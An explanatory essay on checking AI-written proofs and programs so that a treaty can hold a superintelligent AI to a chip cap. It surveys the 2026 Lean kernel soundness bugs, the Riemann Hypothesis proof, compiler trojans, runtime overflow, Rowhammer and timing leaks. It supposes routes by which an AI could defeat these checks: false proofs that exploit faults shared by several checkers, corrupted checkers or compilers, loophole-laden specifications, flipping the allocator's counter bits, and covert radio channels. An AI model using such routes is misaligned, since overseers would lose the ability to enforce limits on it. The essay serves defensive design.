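| Use the comparator, a tool for hostile proofs | hostile code and altered statements | a fault that affects every checker used, a hole in the sandbox, or a wrong statement |

The humans in the treaty would need the strongest check. It has five steps:

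1. The humans write the statement themselves, on a computer that the AI can't reach.
2. The comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, because building a Lean proof can run code inside it.
3. The comparator exports the proof object as plain data. Nothing that can run as a program leaves the sandbox.
4. Outside the sandbox, several checkers go through the data.
5. The comparator confirms that the statement they accepted is the one the humans wrote.

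A treaty could make the second step unnecessary by requiring the AI to send only the exported data. The humans could then check the proof without running any code from the AI.

### The faults of 2026

Early in 2026 an expert used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for faults in proof checkers, and found seven proofs of falsehood that Rocq accepted and two that Nanoda accepted, but none that Lean's official kernel accepted. In March Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that fooling several kernels at once was fundamentally harder than fooling one.

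On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if we start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it's even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd, we always reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda.

According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two checkers had unrelated faults. Lean's kernel didn't check one part of some nested data types. Nanoda did, but it failed to check a name in expressions that pick a component out of a record. The false proof relied on both faults. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers proposed a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda fault, which was fixed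 about a week before the report on Lean.

Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report on Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that AI models had become strong enough to find such faults, and later discoveries support him. The table lists the main faults in Lean's official kernel that summer, but leaves out some that couldn't have affected anyone using the comparator.

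| Repaired | Fault | Repair | Found by | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | a missing check on the contents of one kind of definition | added the check | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | the comparator blocked it |
| 28 July | part of some nested data types went unchecked | added the check | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | the latest Nanoda rejected the proof |
| 10 August | the kernel failed to recognize some types that might stand for statements | widened the test | not named | Nanoda didn't share it |
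| 21 August | the kernel could fail to notice that something was a statement | the kernel now rejects unclear cases | not named; OpenAI's models produced one of the false proofs | none from Nanoda, which accepted a false proof too |
| 21 August | whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | simplified the record of past comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with its internal models | Nanoda rejected both false proofs |

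The first row comes from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, and the later ones come from the notes to the next three releases, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* and *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*. *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* reported a series of extra checks and three soundness faults found by AI "adversarial testing". These faults may include the two from August. The August release also dealt with faults in the software underneath the kernel, which are a problem for any program, not just proof checkers.

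De Moura's claim holds in a weaker form. A second checker did help in most of these cases. Getting a false proof past two checkers was harder than getting one past a single checker, but it still happened twice in a month. The false proof in July needed two separate faults to get through. In August, one of the faults was in both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, although different people had written them in different languages.

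The Collatz disproof was also easy to doubt, because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false proof that an allocator respects its cap would look just like the proof the humans were hoping for. The humans should keep every proof object and check it again whenever someone repairs a checker. If a repaired checker rejects an old proof, they should stop the program until they know why. Stopping it wouldn't undo any harm it had already done.

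### How much a second checker helps

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the false proofs it receives. If their failures are independent, the probability that both accept the same false proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each checker's failures come from faults that both checkers have. The probability that both fail is then about

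0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000,

which is 50 times as high. The remaining, independent failures add less than one in a million. If a third checker had the same shared faults, adding it would hardly help.

These figures are for false proofs that arise by accident, but a superintelligence would choose its proof. If a single false proof gets past every checker and the AI can find it, the AI will succeed, however rare such proofs are. The humans therefore need to estimate how likely it is that the AI can find one.

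Suppose there is an even chance that any given checker has a fault the AI can find. If the faults are unrelated, the AI would defeat two checkers at most a quarter of the time, and five checkers at most 1 time in 32. It might do worse, because it can't always combine unrelated faults in one proof. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that all the checkers share a fault it can find, its chance of success stays above 5 per cent no matter how many checkers are added.

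The independence of the checkers therefore matters more than how many there are. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the July fault because he had ported its handling of data types from the official kernel. The developers believe it didn't have the August fault that Lean's kernel shared with Nanoda. Since a mostly independent checker can still contain copied parts, the humans should ask where each part came from. Knight and Leveson found that programmers who work apart can still make the same mistake, so the humans should also ask people who disagree about how to build a checker to write separate ones.

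In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, listed 36 of them, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Some are based on the same earlier checker, which is presumably why Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes kiota as "Not a nanoda fork", nanoda being another checker. Speed isn't much of an obstacle. By the Arena's measure, the official kernel took 34 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, while nanoda took 16 minutes and the fastest checker took about one.

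The Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. According to a message in the Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves the Lean community's discussions, writing such tests had already exposed faults in two external checkers. But Carneiro warns that soundness bugs tend to be in places that developers didn't think to test. The official kernel and Nanoda now reject all 97 invalid proofs, and the tests include cases modelled on faults that both had missed a few months earlier.

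The humans must also consider who wrote the checkers. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an AI agent wrote that entire checker in a programming language designed for AI agents. It accepted two of the invalid proofs, presumably because of honest mistakes, but a superintelligence that could write or influence the checkers could deliberately give them all the same fault. The July case shows that a checker can be dangerously out of date after a week, so the humans also need a way to get new versions that the AI can't tamper with.

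### The regress of verifiers

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that checking a proof leads to an infinite regress. Our trust in a proof depends on our trust in its verifier, which can also be wrong and so needs a verifier of its own, and so on. In practice, the chain usually ends with one fallible human. We therefore never get certainty, "only asymptotically increasing probability of correctness". A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, since a fault could make it wrongly approve its own code.

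Yampolskiy is right that certainty is out of reach, but that is true of all knowledge, even that two plus two is four. His argument doesn't establish how much doubt is left, and each step up the chain of verifiers can leave far less to check. The proof for the xv6 operating system had about 1.6 million lines, while a Lean checker has a few thousand and a Metamath verifier about 300. A person can read 300 lines in an afternoon. He may miss something, but a hundred other people can read the same lines, and any of them can write their own verifier. The regress stops being a practical problem once the last verifier is small enough for many people to inspect separately.

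A more serious difficulty is that adding checks doesn't necessarily keep raising the probability that a proof is correct. More checks make us more confident if errors arise by chance, but they add much less if whoever wrote the proof studied all of them beforehand. At the end of his paper, Yampolskiy asks whether someone could hack a verifier through the proof it is examining. The false Collatz proof showed that this is possible.

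People can regain some of the advantage by choosing the checker after the AI has handed over its proof object and can no longer change it. They could write a new checker or pick a few at random from a large collection. The AI could still guess which mistakes programmers tend to make, but it couldn't search for a fault in a program that didn't exist when it wrote the proof. The de Bruijn criterion makes this possible, because a new checker only has to be a small program that reads stored data.

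### Checkers with proofs of their own

A *verified checker* comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. There are two things to prove:

1. If the checker accepts a statement, the statement really follows from the axioms by the rules of the logic.
2. The axioms and rules never lead to anything false.

A proof of the first would rule out programming errors like those in the table above, if the formal description of the rules is right and the compiler and hardware work. A program that skipped a necessary check wouldn't satisfy the theorem. Carneiro wrote his checker in Lean partly because Lean can be used to prove things about programs written in it.

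That work is unfinished. By 2024 Carneiro had written a formal description of most of Lean's rules and proved some basic facts about it, but he hadn't proved that the checker follows the rules. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Lean4Lean*, still describes progress and "some theorems". The attempt at formalization also exposed an error in his earlier proof on paper, which people had relied on. He had claimed to prove that every expression has essentially only one type, but the proof depended on a faulty lemma, so he now calls the claim a conjecture. He still believes it, and needs some form of it to prove the checker correct.

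The MetaCoq project has produced a verified kernel for Rocq, and Carneiro uses it as a model. The kernel's correctness proof assumes that every calculation in Rocq's logic eventually ends. Rocq can't prove this assumption about itself, for a reason that affects every verified checker.

The reason is again Gödel's theorem of 1931, now called his second incompleteness theorem. Let *L* be a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic, and *C* a checker for it. Suppose *L* could prove both of these:

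- *C* never accepts a proof of 0 = 1.
- *C* accepts every valid proof in *L*.

Together they imply that *L* contains no valid proof of 0 = 1, which means that *L* is consistent. But by Gödel's theorem, *L* can't prove that. For a reasonably written checker, *L* can prove the second claim, so it can't prove the first. (Without the second claim there would be no obstacle. A checker that rejects everything never accepts a proof of 0 = 1, and *L* can easily prove this, but the checker is useless.)

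To prove that *C* never accepts a falsehood, we therefore have to assume more than *L* does. In earlier work, Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if a stronger version of set theory is. This version adds any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals* to the usual axioms, known as ZFC. These cardinals are infinities so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. The error he found later doesn't affect this result, but because of some features added in Lean 4, the proof no longer directly covers the whole system.

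A proof that assumes more than Lean's axioms will hardly reassure anyone who doubts those axioms, but the axioms are probably the humans' smallest concern. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the July fault was a programming error and not a flaw in Lean's logic. The other repairs in the table were also changes to the program. A superintelligence might discover a contradiction in set theory that mathematicians have missed for a century, but looking for another missing check would be much easier.

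The humans can reduce both risks by asking for proofs in a simpler logic. The proof for the chip allocator needs only arithmetic on whole numbers, with no large infinities or nested data types. A treaty could require a logic with a tiny kernel and leave the AI to write out in full whatever a richer logic would have shortened. The Arena already includes a checker called mini that covers only part of Lean and declines proofs that use nested data types. It could handle 105 of the 150 valid proofs and accepted none of the invalid ones. The Zulip Chat Archive message that introduced mini says it should be sound for the part it covers, then adds, "It probably isn't", and invites readers to find the holes.

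## How the Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026 was accepted unread

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that none of them had read. It came from an AI that had gotten ahead of the mathematician working with it. This case is the closest to the position of the humans in the treaty.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof only as Lean code, which runs to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge thought a full written version would be unreadable. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in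 the parts Claude had worked out.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann guessed that all these other points have real part 1/2. Most mathematicians believed him, but few expected a proof soon. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

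Eight days before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explained what to test before believing Lean code that an AI has written. On 21 November the people who develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified in a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof met all four of the post's criteria: the formal statement was the right one, the library compiled, the code proved that statement, and the proof was valid. On the day of the release, Hindustan Times had expected the checking to take weeks.

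### From source code to inert data

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of his checks as they came in. He first compiled the code, which means having Lean turn the author's scripts into full proof objects. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. By the next day dozens of other people had compiled them too and obtained the same proof file.

The technology site ENTER.CO reports that somebody also rebuilt the whole project on a machine with no network connection. The resulting proof file, more than 61.5 billion bytes long, was identical to the earlier one. This makes it very unlikely that a fault or an intruder on one computer had altered the file. It doesn't rule out malicious code in the source, because such code could produce the same file on every machine.

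The later checks dealt with that risk by using only the exported file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides this file for download with cryptographic fingerprints, so anyone can confirm they have the same file. Repeating the main checks takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, which many universities and companies have in a single server.

Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files, and 378 files that Mathlib relies on, with the official copies and found them identical. This mattered because a doctored copy of Mathlib could have given "zeta function" a different meaning.

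### Which checkers accepted it

These were the results on the evening of 20 November. A thread is one of the streams of calculation that a computer runs in parallel.

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | no errors | 16:43 |
| Run each compiled file through Lean's kernel | no rejections | about 18:17 |
| Nanoda, on the exported proof | accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads | 19:05 |
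| Con-leche, on the exported proof | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Con-leche's comparison of the statements | all five main theorems matched | 21:19 |
| Lean4lean, on each compiled file | accepted all of them | about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | still running | |
| The comparator, from start to finish | still running | |

Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

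Press reports disagree about which of these programs are verified checkers. ENTER.CO counts both nanoda and con-leche. The joint statement names con-leche and another checker, con-ron, as the two with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Nanoda has no such proof. The proofs for con-leche and con-ron both assume that set theory is consistent.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36 gave no verdict on the proof, because it used a kind of data type that they didn't support. Sutherland got his result from a newer development version of con-leche. Giving no verdict is the right response for a checker that can't handle a proof, but under a treaty, an AI could choose a proof that the humans' best checker can't handle, and they would have to extend the checker in a hurry or do without it. It would be safer to agree on the permitted features and the version of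 the checker in advance, and have the AI rewrite any proof that doesn't fit.

It is also unclear whether the official kernel had checked the exported proof. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had, but ENTER.CO reports that Sutherland's two remaining checks with that kernel were still running on 22 November. Somebody else may have finished such a run, or the statement may refer to the separate check of each file, which was complete. The difference matters a little because Sutherland compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, the August release, so the file-by-file check presumably lacked the tests that the developers added to the kernel in September.

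Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Both are a little too confident, since Lean's kernel and nanoda had shared a fault as recently as August. Con-leche's acceptance is better evidence because con-leche has a correctness proof. But con-leche is built with Lean, so anyone relying on its guarantee should find out which checkers have accepted the correctness proof.

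### The axioms and the statement

The five main theorems relied on only three axioms, all standard. The first lets us treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second, the axiom of choice, lets us pick a member of any nonempty collection. The third lets us treat equivalent objects as equal, as when we say that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. Lean's core contains other axioms, including one that stands in for any unfinished proof, so it was important that the theorems didn't use them.

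It remained to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann Hypothesis. The communities wrote a short file that contained the statement without a proof and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proved, and found them identical. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's definition is:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any whole number *n* ≥ 0, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

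The second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib therefore assigns it an arbitrary one there. A proof's value depends on such details. Adding the condition that the real part of *s* is greater than 1, for example, would have made the statement easy to prove and of no interest, because mathematicians have long known that there are no zeros in that region.

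People wrote this definition before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they and others built the theory behind it. In the same project, they proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and the step between terms have no common factor. Faulty definitions would probably have hindered that proof. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

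### What stayed open

ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians around the world. It adds that Rubinstein had already published a draft explanation of the methods for his colleagues.

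By December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI.

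Mathematicians were also working through a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without help from AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier. The draft became public a few hours after Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI.

### What a treaty could copy

The humans in the treaty could copy most of this procedure, and a proof's length would be no reason to refuse it. The Riemann Hypothesis proof had about ten times as many lines as the proof for the xv6 operating system, and con-leche still checked it in only a few minutes.

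The Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line once the zeta function is defined, but the statement of a treaty proof would include an entire program, written by the AI and possibly millions of lines long. When comparing statements, the humans would have to confirm that the specification was theirs and, as an extra step, that the program was the one the AI had delivered. A computer can do both by comparing texts, so nobody has to understand the program.

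Volunteers all over the world took part, which would be harder to copy. Anyone could download Alpöge's proof, but a proof about the AI's program would reveal the program, which the parties might want to keep secret from thieves or saboteurs. They could limit access to inspectors from several institutions that don't trust one another, but then far fewer people could notice a mistake.

### Where the comparison breaks down

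The greatest difference is where the statement came from. Mathematicians had discussed the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years and knew hundreds of its consequences, so they could recognize a wrong version. A treaty term such as "chips granted" would be new, the parties would have negotiated its wording under pressure, and there would be no known theorems to test it against. If the AI had helped draft the term, the comparison could succeed perfectly even though the term contained a loophole the AI had written.

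The hypothesis is also purely about numbers, so its proof needs no world model, whereas even the chip cap needs a small one.

Mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, so if all the checkers had failed, they would have accepted a bad proof of a statement that was probably true. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the checkers than it seems. Other proofs may one day confirm the hypothesis, but that won't show that the checkers worked. The same failure would do much more harm in a treaty, because an AI would need a false proof precisely when its program could break the treaty term.

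No one tested the procedure against an adversary either. Nothing suggests that Alpöge or Claude wanted to deceive anybody. Sutherland notes that he ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an AI from the company behind the proof helped to check it. Claude's involvement did little harm, because other people repeated the work with the same files. Under a treaty, a superintelligence with access to the checking computers could change the reported result without finding a fault in any checker.

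The communities announced their "full confidence" while at least some planned checks were still running. That was reasonable, since they could have withdrawn the announcement if a check had failed. A treaty should require every named check to finish before the program starts, because an AI with too many chips might otherwise do something irreversible before the checks finish.

### Whether the humans need to understand the proof

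Mathematicians want to understand Alpöge's proof because its ideas may help them with other problems. The humans in the treaty only want to know whether the allocator keeps within its cap, and an unexplained proof is nearly as good for that as an explained one. Mathematicians can already use the new result in this way, because the code also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Many theorems in number theory had assumed this, and people can now rely on those theorems without knowing why the assumption holds.

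Still, someone who understands a proof can notice things that a checker can't. Suppose the specification mistakenly assumed that only 10,000 chips exist. The proof of the cap would then be very easy, and a checker would accept it. A person who followed the proof would see that it never used the allocator's test on each request, and would probably ask why.

The humans could get the same warning by trying to verify programs they had deliberately broken. If the AI could still prove the cap after they had deleted the allocator's test, the proof must depend on the mistaken assumption instead of the test.

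Understanding a proof also makes people less dependent on the AI that wrote it. If the parties lowered the cap to 8,000 chips, an engineer who understood the allocator's short proof could change the number and check that every step still worked. With a proof of several million lines, they would have to go back to the AI, which could delay or ask for something in return. They therefore have good reason to prefer a program whose proof a person can follow, even if the program is slower.

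An argument that people understand gives them a reason to believe the result without relying on the checkers. Masullo's draft could do this for the Riemann Hypothesis if it is right. For a treaty, the humans could ask a different AI to prove the same statement in a simpler logic, without seeing the first proof. If the allocator could exceed its cap, an honest second AI would fail to find a proof, and might find a list of requests that makes the allocator exceed it.

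## From the proved program to the running machine

Even if every checker accepts the proof that the repaired allocator stays within its cap, the proof covers only the program's six lines of text. The treaty limits the chips that real machines use, and a machine may fail to do what the text requires.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that nobody can prove a running program correct. He reasoned that logic can establish facts about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, like a number. But a running program is a physical process, and we can learn what it will do only from experience. Cohn made much the same point a year later in warning about the VIPER chip.

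The usual reply is that proofs about programs are conditional. The allocator's proof shows that if the machine follows a certain description, the chips granted never exceed 10,000. Engineers can test whether the machine follows that description. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about protecting an autonomous helicopter from hackers, adds that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so developers can focus their tests on those assumptions.

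This reply concedes that certainty is impossible, but it is a good answer for ordinary engineering. It is weaker against a superintelligence. Tests cover only some of the circumstances a machine may meet, and the AI could search for one that they missed. The humans therefore want as few conditions as possible, each simple enough to examine thoroughly. They have to rely on at least these five:

| Step | What the humans have to assume |
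|---|---|
| Compilation | the machine code does what the program's text requires |
| Runtime | the support code that the program relies on works |
| Hardware | the processor and memory behave as the proof describes |
| Identity | the machine has loaded the proved program |
| Coverage | no other machine is running a program that breaks the treaty |

### A compiler that hides its own alterations

People write most programs in languages such as C or Lean, and a compiler translates them into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it compiles without leaving any trace in the source code people read. He had tried this on the Unix C compiler.

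He first changed the compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognize its own source code and put both changes into the new compiler it was producing. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result and deleted the changes from the source. From then on, the installed compiler turned its own clean source into another doctored compiler, and the clean source of the login program into a program with the secret password.

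A compiler can retain something no longer in its source because people usually compile each version with the previous one. Thompson's harmless example is the code "\v", which stands for the vertical tab character. Somebody first had to write in the compiler's source that "\v" means character number 11. After that, the source could define "\v" as "\v", because the installed compiler already translated it as 11.

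Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from a compiler they can't trust. This is a problem for a treaty that relies on a proof about source code. Necula and Lee avoided having to trust the compiler by proving facts about the machine code itself, and the humans should demand a proof about the machine code of the AI's program.

But the humans' checker is a program too. A doctored compiler could detect when it is compiling a proof checker and alter the checker to accept any proof that contains a certain number. All checkers built with that compiler would have the same fault, even if different people had written them in different languages. This is a realistic worry, since Rust's main compiler and Clang, a common compiler for C++, both use a tool called LLVM to generate machine code. Bernstein (2023), in *Verifying leangoppa*, warns users of his Lean proofs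 that malicious code anywhere in the Lean software can compromise the check.

David Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's trick. The humans compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, it should produce exactly the same bytes from that source as the program did. A difference reveals that something is wrong. The test fails only if both compilers contain the same trick, so the humans should choose an unrelated compiler that the AI had no chance to influence.

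### Compilers with proofs

The humans could also use a compiler with a proof that it translates correctly. The best known is CompCert, whose Rocq-checked proof covers every C program it successfully compiles. If the program runs without undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array, the machine code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

There is good evidence that the proof makes a difference. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their finding that CompCert's verified middle stages had none of the faults they found in the middle stages of every other compiler. They did find faults in CompCert's unverified parts, some of which silently produced wrong code.

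However, CompCert must itself be compiled. Its developers wrote most of it in Rocq, which converts it into the language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then translates that. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* explains how this can go wrong when a programmer declares a function in Rocq without defining it and supplies the code in OCaml. For example, the programmer might declare that the function always returns at least 3, but supply code that returns 0. Rocq will accept a proof that the test "is the result at least 3?" always returns true, but in the running program it will return false.

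CompCert contains no declarations of this kind, and they are easy to search for. The analysis also assumes that CompCert's developers would never deliberately exploit a fault in Rocq, which is a harder problem. That assumption is reasonable for those developers, but the humans couldn't make it about a compiler that the AI had written.

CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, does without the outside compiler. According to *Computational Logic* (2017), its developers wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in the proof assistant HOL4, and used HOL4 itself to translate the compiler into machine code. The argument has three lines:

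1. For every program *p*, the machine code compile(*p*) behaves as *p* does.
2. If *s* is the compiler's own source code, then compile(*s*) = *b*, where *b* is a particular string of bytes.
3. Therefore *b* behaves as *s* does.

HOL4 proves the second line by working through the function step by step, as it would any other calculation. No existing compiler produces *b*, so Thompson's trick can't affect *b* unless it has already corrupted HOL4. The humans can reduce that risk by repeating the proof on other machines.

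*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) presents a proof assistant, built with CakeML, whose machine code has been proved to export only facts that are valid in higher-order logic, the logic of the older proof assistant HOL Light. With this proof, the humans would not have to trust that the assistant's source code and compiler are free of mistakes. They would still have to trust the operating system, since CakeML's instructions for Candle require a Linux machine with a C compiler.

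Candle can't check Lean proofs. The treaty could require proofs in higher-order logic instead, and a superintelligence can be asked to do the extra work of writing them.

### The code underneath

A compiled program usually relies on a *runtime*, support code that does jobs such as finding free memory. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes discovering in April 2026 how much can go wrong in that code.

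The program was lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This specification is weak by itself, because two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. But the program also passed the test suite, according to Lean (2026).

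Gopinathan asked Claude to look for faults. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up because the code was verified. In about 19 hours, Claude ran the program on more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the file's own size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several billion gigabytes made the program crash. No one had written a specification for this part, so no one could have proved it correct.

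The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, and this sum wraps round at 2⁶⁴. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read the whole file into them, which can overwrite adjacent memory. The same mistake allowed the original chip allocator to exceed its cap. The runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and any Lean program that tried to allocate that much memory could trigger it.

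Neither fault makes lean-zip's theorems false. Both differ from the soundness bugs in proof checking, and a Lean user who only wants to check a theorem might never notice them. But the humans in the treaty care about what the machine does. If a file could overwrite the allocator's counter, the AI could exceed the cap even though the allocator's proof was valid.

One remedy is to verify the runtime as well. According to *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, the machine code that CakeML produces includes a verified runtime, with proofs covering the code that recycles memory and handles very large numbers. For a small program, it's simpler to have no runtime. The allocator needs only a few numbers, so it can keep them in fixed memory locations and never need more.

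### What a model of the processor omits

A proof about machine code still depends on a description of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in one such description, but a processor can also fail to match a correct one. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got division slightly wrong. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one in nine billion random divisions. Ordinary tests could easily miss a fault that rare, but an AI that knew about it could write a program that performed those divisions. Chip makers have since used proof assistants to verify their arithmetic circuits.

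Some physical effects aren't in the description. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Suppose the allocator has granted 9,000 chips and its counter is at 9,000. If the counter's bit worth 8,192 changes from 1 to 0, the counter falls to 808 and the allocator will grant another 9,192 chips. The AI would then have 18,192, although the allocator had followed every instruction correctly. The proof relied on the invariant *c* = *g*, which is guaranteed only if a stored number stays the same until the program changes it.

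Formal descriptions of processors often leave out timing too. Processors keep copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so a program can find out what another program has been reading by measuring how long its own reads take. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit this. A processor often guesses which instructions will come next and carries them out early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the data remain in the cache. A proof based on a formal description that covers only registers and memory can't rule out this leak, because the description leaves out the cache.

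The seL4 kernel has one of the strongest proofs of this kind. It shows that in a properly configured system, no program can learn anything about another without permission. But *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, which developers have to prevent by other means.

A superintelligence might also find physical effects that nobody has thought of. Mordechai Guri and colleagues made ordinary computers transmit data by radio using only memory reads and writes in a particular rhythm. A proof that the AI sends messages only to listed recipients wouldn't rule this out, because reading and writing memory doesn't count as sending a message under the program's specification.

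Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors but doesn't stop every Rowhammer attack. Shielding blocks radio signals. The most effective precaution is probably to run the allocator on its own computer, so that the AI has no nearby memory to read repeatedly and no shared cache to time. The AI could then affect the allocator only by sending it requests, and the proof covers every possible request.

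### The helicopter trials

HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, provides some evidence of how well verified software survives an attack on a real machine. The programme worked on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a team of professional hackers broke into the helicopter's computers and gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

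One of the helicopter's computers flies the aircraft, and another, the mission computer, handles tasks such as running the camera and the radio link to the ground. The mission computer originally ran one large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages around seL4, the kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. They first put the old software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 kept separate from everything else. They then split the software into several parts with narrow connections between them, and rewrote the parts that mattered most for security. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, and the engineers expected it to have weaknesses.

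DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the hackers then had six weeks to break in and failed. The testers next gave them complete control of the camera's part of the computer, and they couldn't break out of it, even though they also had all the code and documentation. In February 2017 the testers repeated the attack in flight, using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept operating safely. The two accounts differ about the crew. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions a safety pilot who didn't touch the controls, while DARPA describes two test pilots at the controls who noticed no difference from the old software.

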